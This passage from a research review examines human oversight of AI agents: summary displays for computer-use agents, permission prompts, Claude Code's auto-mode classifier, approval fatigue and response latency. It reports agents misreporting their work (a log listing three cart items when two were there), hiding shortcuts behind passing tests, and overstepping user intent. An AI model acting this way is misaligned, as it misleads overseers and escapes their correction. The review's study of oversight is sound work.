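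She doesn't need either kind of match to decide about the claim in front of her. She can compare the hotel rate with the policy herself, and if the claim is within the rules, it doesn't matter how the agent reached its decision, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on how a model came to write it. The agent's real reasons matter when she wants to know how it will treat claims she won't open. An audit sample of those claims is better evidence of that than the agent's account of its reasoning. So is a log of what the agent did, which software can record independently of what the model writes.

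## Summaries of what a computer-use agent did

A computer-use agent works in a browser or another program as a person would, by clicking, typing and scrolling. Software can take screenshots as the agent works, giving an overseer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. The difficulty for the overseer is the amount there is to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.

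An overseer therefore needs a shorter display that still lets her find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues looked for one in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

### What the screen shows

The researchers used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft program whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. The user types a task, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, one panel lists the steps of the plan, with a line of text for every action. When the user collapses a step, a short summary replaces its actions. A second panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The agent then gives a final answer with a summary.

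Some of these items are better evidence than others. The plan shows what the agent intended, while the action lines, group summaries and final answer are the agent's own account of what it did. Only the live view and the screenshots show the web pages themselves.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent and come back later. They asked it to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

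| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 8 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Tuna appetizers | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 | 1 |

The results were therefore wrong in 1 of 9, 5 of 10 and 10 of 12 completed attempts. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log read the same as it would have for a successful order, so the participant could catch the error only by looking at the cart.

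The other errors were also small. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although the heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. The table therefore counts failures of the person and the agent together, including some errors that the person noticed.

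Some participants had doubts and went ahead anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it", which in the terms used here is reliance with little trust. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough, which may well have been reasonable for this task.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

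Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first.

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- The **citation** display was a short paragraph with the answer, its justification and an outline of the process.
- The **specification** had two lists. One gave the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. The other gave assumptions, or choices the agent had made that the user hadn't specified, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

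In all three displays, users could click on an item to open screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and could still view the full Magentic-UI record. The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so they ticked any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

Each participant judged nine finished tasks, three with each display:

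| Display | Correct when the agent was wrong | Correct when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each display was tested on different tasks, and only two tasks in each set had wrong answers. One of the wrong answers shown with the specification was that no gym near a park in Manhattan offers classes before 7 am, which many people would doubt whatever the display. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so even the largest gap could be due to chance. On some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

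People with the specification also opened the full record more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display). Some found the specification confusing because it didn't show how the agent had reached its answer. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from leading people to open the record.

### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

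A process can look reasonable even when the agent carries it out badly. "Search the recipe site for tuna appetizers" is the right step, and its box in the flowchart looks the same whether or not the agent scrolls down. The expense agent's process (read the receipt, convert the currency, file the claim) would be identical for all 1,000 claims, including the 40 wrong ones.

Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable-looking process lowers the estimated chance of error only from 10 to about 9 per cent. An overseer who checks answers whenever the chance of error is above 5 per cent should still check this one.

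An outline of the process, such as a flowchart, can show that the agent skipped a step, but not that it did a step badly. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that people with children recommended, and one participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Participants also accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence. One wrote that the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". This test is reasonable only if the person can think of all the criteria, and selection neglect makes the missing ones easy to overlook.

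### Faster, no more accurate and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and recruited 12 new participants. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Icons beside each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant screenshot, log entry or code. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

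The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. For example, participants who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds around their averages, so the 41-second gap is about two-thirds of the spread, and the correction brings g to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

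| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface, compared with 22 with the old one, and caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

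The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, participants' average confidence was 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the figures were 4.71 and 4.82. An overseer who rechecks whenever she feels unsure would have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary display, but with the new interface her doubts would not have helped her find them.

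Twelve participants are too few to settle any of this. The interval for accuracy runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 22 points better, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and that comparison is one of several and is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The researchers acknowledge the low statistical power and note that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

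Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, though they didn't test the ticks separately. Under their rule, the failed pizza order would have had a green tick next to "three items in the cart", linked to a screenshot of a cart with two items. A user who opened the screenshot would see the error, but the tick gives her a reason not to open it.

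Participants also tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In one task, the agent had to find which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts when they joined. It named only one of the three. Someone could confirm everything on the screen about that person without discovering the other two.

### Plans as stand-ins for actions

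Professional users take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Several developers judged an agent's work largely by its plan, as if the agent had done what the plan described. One looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between.

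Reviewing the plan instead of the code is tempting because the plan is much shorter, and the developers had often spent time drafting it with the agent. They also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries of its changes. They rarely watched the agent at work, but this was less risky because they mostly gave it small tasks. Not everyone took these shortcuts, and one developer read every line of code that was going into a larger system. The interviews show that some developers take these shortcuts, but not how common this is or how many errors get through as a result.

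In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the assistant's plan, and some could approve or correct each step as it ran. This involvement helped people repair some bad plans and errors. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it did not make people's trust match the quality of the plan and the results more closely. The researchers suggest that plausible plans may have led people to trust the assistant when it was wrong.

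The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, but its design shows how a sensible plan can go wrong. The program turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, so it could carry out only one of the two trades in a step such as "buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars".

Sometimes an agent's plan and output both look right, but it makes an error in the steps between them. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the test's tolerance. A less typical fly could have produced a badly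 wrong figure. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's run.

The laboratory also used a quick visual check. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the researcher plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should move in alternation. If they don't, the agent is probably analysing the wrong data. But the plot can't reveal every error. For example, the programming language Python counts video frames from zero, while MATLAB counts them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is attached to the wrong frame, but the plot still looks plausible.

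### Looking harder after a visible failure

Overseers who can't review every run have to decide which ones to check closely. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI how they do this. The users checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, and when the AI had been doing well. The first two reasons fit the checking threshold, which rises when a check takes more effort or an error does less harm. The third is sound only if the earlier successes were real, and someone who accepted them without checking can't know that. One user said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

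The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it had a silent defect that the supplied checks missed. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked the code more than the task required, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. For example, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

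Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but only briefly. The second figure comes from just six people, though, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed roughly 40 per cent of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure, so seeing a failure helped modestly at best.

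If scrutiny does fall that quickly, it falls much faster than the evidence warrants. When an agent that has failed one of six tasks succeeds at the next, its observed failure rate drops only from 17 to 14 per cent. And if people check because they see failures, a summary that leaves out failed attempts may also lead them to check less.

### Which features helped

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several promising features only as part of a larger display, so their results can't show how much each one contributed.

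| Feature | Tested as part of a display | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated requirements | Specification and new interface | Letting users edit them, with software tracking whether the agent meets them |
| Stated assumptions | Specification and new interface | Letting users change an assumption after the run |
| Links from claims to screenshots | All three short displays and new interface | Letting users click any part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it |
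| What the agent looked for and didn't find | Unticked requirements, later split into "unknown" and "contradicted" | Summaries of dead ends and alternative routes |

The evidence for individual features comes from what participants said and did. In the second study, two people used the list of assumptions to find errors. Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays conveyed unjustified confidence. In the third study, highlighted screenshots helped people find details they might otherwise have missed. Participants also relied heavily on the requirements, which has a downside if the ticks made them overconfident.

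Passi and Singh proposed letting users click on any part of an output, and the hand-made links in the new interface do something similar. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling users what a passed check does and doesn't establish, and highlighting requirements that nobody has tested, but they didn't try either idea.

The specification and the new interface both based their ticks on the agent's own account, which was a weakness. For some requirements, software could check the web page instead. For example, a program that counted the items in the cart would have put a red cross next to the pizza order. That wouldn't work for a requirement such as "uses a reliable source", where a question mark and a link to the page would be less misleading than a tick.

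## Permission prompts in coding agents

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. A permission prompt makes them look, at least briefly. Before changing a file or running a command, the agent stops and shows the proposed action to the developer, who approves or refuses it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

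The prompt comes early enough to prevent harm, but it usually tells the developer very little. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays mostly accompany file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To know what she is approving, the developer would have to open the script and work out why the agent needs it. Of the 290 reports of agent trouble in that study, uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and letting the agent approve everything automatically contributed to 80.

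### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

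| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 were calculated from the published figures.) If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous ones. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

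The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published these results while announcing that the classifier would become the default for many customers, and it benefits when customers let its agents run longer. It doesn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them, so they may have resembled the ones its engineers designed the classifier to block. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so by the threshold rule they had little reason to check, and developers working on real projects might do better. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

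To compare the two, we also need the share of harmless commands that each refused, which the test doesn't give. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers approved harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about −1.5, meaning they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and strongly inclined to approve both. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people.

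### Reading the approval rates

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. The rate also excludes commands that run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

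Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people look harder at plans, which seems plausible, since plans, unlike many commands, are in plain language. But plans may also need changing more often, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for a revision. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from scrutiny.

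The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is better evidence of a problem, because all the commands in that comparison were dangerous. Fifty harmless prompts are only a weak reason to relax. Suppose a developer needs five seconds to read a command, and running a dangerous one would lose her eight hours of work. Even if she catches only 17 per cent of the dangerous commands she reads, reading is worth her time when more than about one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Fifty harmless prompts can't show that dangerous commands are rarer than that, because even if one in 100 were dangerous, she would still see 50 harmless ones in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

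Some of the fall may have occurred because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so were more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. It is also unclear whether the testers stopped reading or just became more willing to approve commands, as people do in the prevalence effect. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands early on and 0.5 per cent later, this greater willingness to approve would explain the whole fall, even if they could still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones equally well.

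### When a classifier decides first

The classifier is part of auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. Reads and searches went ahead unchecked, as did edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo later. The classifier checked all other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its fast first stage tended to block, and a slower second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification couldn't affect its decisions.

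When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually tries a safer route, though it may ask the developer for permission. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

To see what such a filter does to the mix of prompts, suppose first that it sent every blocked action to the developer. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. For every 10,000 actions that reach the classifier, these rates give:

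| Dangerous among all actions | Actions blocked | Dangerous among those blocked | Dangerous among those allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 123 | 68% | 1 in 580 |

In the middle row, a developer who would have faced 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, now faces 48, about eight of them dangerous. She should read each one closely and be much more willing to refuse, but after years of harmless prompts she will be used to approving them without reading closely.

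The real share is harder to work out, because Claude Code doesn't pass every block on to the developer. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries, so three in a row suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misreading the same task. Twenty blocks in a session are weaker evidence of either, since 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false blocks. Once manual approval resumes, the developer also sees ordinary commands again, which lowers the dangerous share. Anthropic hasn't reported the actual share.

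The filter also lets some dangerous actions through without a prompt. In the middle row, it misses 1.7 of the ten dangerous actions, whereas a person who caught 13.6 per cent would miss 8.6. A reviewer who caught nine of the ten would do better than the filter, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The filter's miss rate is based on only 52 test cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

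In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so her review might add more in such cases than the testers' reviews did with planted commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

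### Attention to the prompts that remain

No published study appears to have measured how closely developers read the permission prompts that remain after a classifier has filtered out the rest. The nearest evidence is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

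One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This raised the share of prompts about actions that went too far from 39 to 70 per cent. The second group approved 46.1 per cent of those seven actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the first group, although people who knew the share had risen should have refused more. Yan didn't test the difference and it could easily be chance, but there is no sign that people checked the filtered prompts more carefully.

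A third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group with no filter. The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so those who answered were probably more permissive. Yan suggests that interfaces should make clear that "ask" only postpones a decision.

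Some of these approvals may have been sensible. More than 80 per cent of people in every group who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few would mind. The session was also too short to show how people respond after weeks of prompts.

Fewer prompts should help if repetition wears people down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but gets steadily worse after a set number of reviews. When the decline began after 25 reviews, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through if the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 42 per cent if it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has yet measured the real fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands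 even early in a session. If developers resemble them, reducing the number of prompts will remove only a small part of the problem, and the prompts will also have to become easier to judge.

Anthropic's method could help fill the gap. A company could occasionally replace the text of a filtered prompt with a dangerous command, as airports plant images of weapons in X-ray scans of bags, and record whether its own developers refuse it. The company would also have to count how often they refuse harmless prompts.

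### How developers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. (They could choose more than one answer.)

Many of the respondents' reasons for checking more carefully fit the checking threshold. About 77 per cent do so when a request would write or delete something or raise the agent's privileges, and 64 per cent when it is unexpected. Some interviewees relax when the agent works in an isolated environment, where a mistake does less harm. But a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests.

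Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learns from past clicks will also learn people's lapses. Anthropic's classifier sometimes made a similar mistake by treating one earlier approval as consent to a new action.

One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit he had meant to set. The same uncertainty arises when a classifier blocks an action and the agent looks for an alternative, but in that case the developer may not know that anything was blocked.

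Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its commands much more carefully than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the others), and adjusting for how much they used agents left most of the gap.

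Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. This correlation is self-reported and doesn't concern classifiers, but it gives little reason to expect that people who see fewer prompts will read each one more carefully. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without careful checking. They may be more careful people, or a concrete change may be easier to judge than a command. Only 20 per cent of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no record to sample for an audit.

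### Interrupting instead of approving

Some developers stop approving each action and step in only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

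Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent at a prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, so we would expect some increase in interruptions after such a move. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. A rise in interruptions doesn't show that developers check the agent as much overall as they did before, because it leaves out the refusals they used to make at prompts.

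The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Interrupting works well for these problems because an agent that has misunderstood a task may work on it for minutes before the mistake matters. It does little to prevent damage from a single destructive command, which can finish before the developer has read it.

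## Outputs and reports that arrive late

Interruptions can come too late to prevent damage. Overseers may also wait for an answer to appear, receive a report only after the agent has acted, or find out weeks later whether an output was right. A late report takes away the finance officer's chance to stop a payment. She keeps that chance when she only waits for an answer, but the wait can change what she thinks of the answer.

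### Two seconds or nine

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 American adults a GPT-4o chat assistant. Some did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. Replies began 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each prompt, depending on the group, and then appeared at the same pace for everyone.

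On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the thoughtfulness of replies at 5.76 when they took 2 seconds to arrive, 6.09 when they took 9 and 6.11 when they took 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the ratings after 20 seconds didn't clearly differ from either. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it made little or no difference.

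All the replies came from the same model, and the researchers' software held them back until the time was up. The wait was therefore unrelated to quality, and people should have trusted the replies equally after 2 seconds and after 20. Trusting slower replies more may be reasonable elsewhere, because some models do spend longer on a problem to answer it more accurately. But an overseer usually can't tell whether a pause comes from extra computation, a busy server or a designer's choice. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants might slow replies down on purpose, but warn that this can mislead users about how much reasoning took place.

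The effect is small and not very certain. Only two of the seven ratings, thoughtfulness and usefulness, changed with the delay. After a standard correction for seven tests, the result for thoughtfulness would be borderline and the result for usefulness would not be significant. Ratings of trust didn't clearly differ. People sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, whatever the delay. Logs of prompts and copying don't measure checking, and nobody had to find an error, so the experiment can't show whether people scrutinise slower replies less.

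### The same words, shown at once

Stronger evidence that delivery affects judgement comes from a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer that the same model had given earlier to the same question, and it chose at random when to do so. A new answer appeared as the model wrote it, which typically took 4.3 seconds, while a reused one appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

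Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually on the screen and when they appeared all at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57 per cent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial (by 12 percentage points) and incorrect (by 7 points). Since the words were identical, voters had become readier to find fault with the instant version rather than better at spotting errors.

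Visitors weren't randomly assigned to see these particular texts in one form or the other, but a comparison based on the random draw gave a similar penalty of 26 points. Part of the penalty may come from contrast, because the rival answer was usually still appearing. However, visitors also gave stored answers fewer thumbs-up when both answers were stored.

Once an answer had begun to appear, a longer wait did not detectably improve people's opinion of it. Chen and colleagues used days when a model's servers were busy to estimate the effect of doubling the time an answer took. The effect on the answer's chance of winning was somewhere between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4. In Tan's experiment, too, people judged answers no more favourably after 20 seconds than after 9. Perhaps people mark an answer down when it seems to have taken no work, but don't reward extra time beyond that.

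When the first answers took twice as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 23 per cent, mostly in the slowest fifth of conversations. Asking a chatbot to explain or justify an answer is one of the easiest checks available. Many follow-up questions have nothing to do with checking, but a slow system may discourage the ones that do.

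### When a slow answer looks worse

People can also trust a system less when it responds slowly. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, asked 1,928 people across seven studies to judge forecasts. In one study, participants imagined that they were sales officers and read that a forecast had arrived, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". They rated the accuracy of an algorithm's slow forecasts at 4.69 out of 7 and its fast ones at 4.91. For a human colleague, the ratings were 4.85 for slow forecasts and 3.34 for fast ones.

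Participants thought that slow forecasters, whether human or algorithm, had made more effort, but they gave only the humans credit for it. About 79 per cent considered forecasting easy for an algorithm, and 81 per cent considered it hard for a person. In two further studies, the researchers described some forecasts as very difficult because little information was available. In the pooled results for humans and algorithms, participants then judged slow forecasts more accurate than fast ones.

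Perceived difficulty could explain why Efendić's results differ from Tan's. People may take a pause before career advice as a sign of thought, but see a pause before a calculation as a fault. Neither team tested this directly, and Efendić's participants only read about delays, whereas Tan's experienced them. In both studies, people judged quality by speed even though speed didn't indicate quality.

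Response time also affected choices involving money. In the last of the seven studies, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and chose three to bet a small bonus on. The researchers randomly described each prediction as having taken about 2 or 12 seconds. Predictions described as fast made up 63.5 per cent of the choices, although they were no more likely to come true.

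### Time the overseer can use

A delay can improve judgement if the overseer has something to work on while waiting. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it was slowed down. Park's thesis on the same question, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes experiments with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

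This looks like a better ability to tell good algorithms from bad ones, not just a change in how readily people follow advice. But the finance officer has only one agent and needs to know which of its claims are wrong. A better sense of its overall accuracy helps only partly with that.

Park's participants could think about the task before they had to decide what to do with the advice. Tan's participants were waiting for a text they hadn't seen. Only five of them described using the time productively, for example to plan the next prompt or reread the instructions. Efendić's participants had no waiting time, so a delay could affect them only as a clue about the forecaster.

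A company that wants a delay to help should therefore show the evidence first. The officer's screen could display the receipt for ten seconds before revealing how the agent classified it. She might not read the receipt in that time, so in a stricter version she would have to enter her own classification first, as Noti and Chen did with estimates about defendants. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect and reduced over-reliance. They also describe a study of coloured warnings in AI-written text, in which readers skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much a burden.

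Ten seconds of thinking time on each of 1,000 outputs adds up to 2.8 hours. Limiting it to the 170 outputs that the good filter flagged in the earlier example reduces the total to 28 minutes, and nearly half of those outputs are wrong.

### While the agent works

Agents often need a minute or more for a task, so the overseer can either watch or come back later. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, most of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

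Pu and colleagues then built a side panel in which a second AI model reads the agent's work as it happens. The panel lists choices the agent made that the user hadn't specified, suggests ideas and answers questions. Sixteen employees used an agent to build small web tools or make video clips, once with the panel and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
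|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
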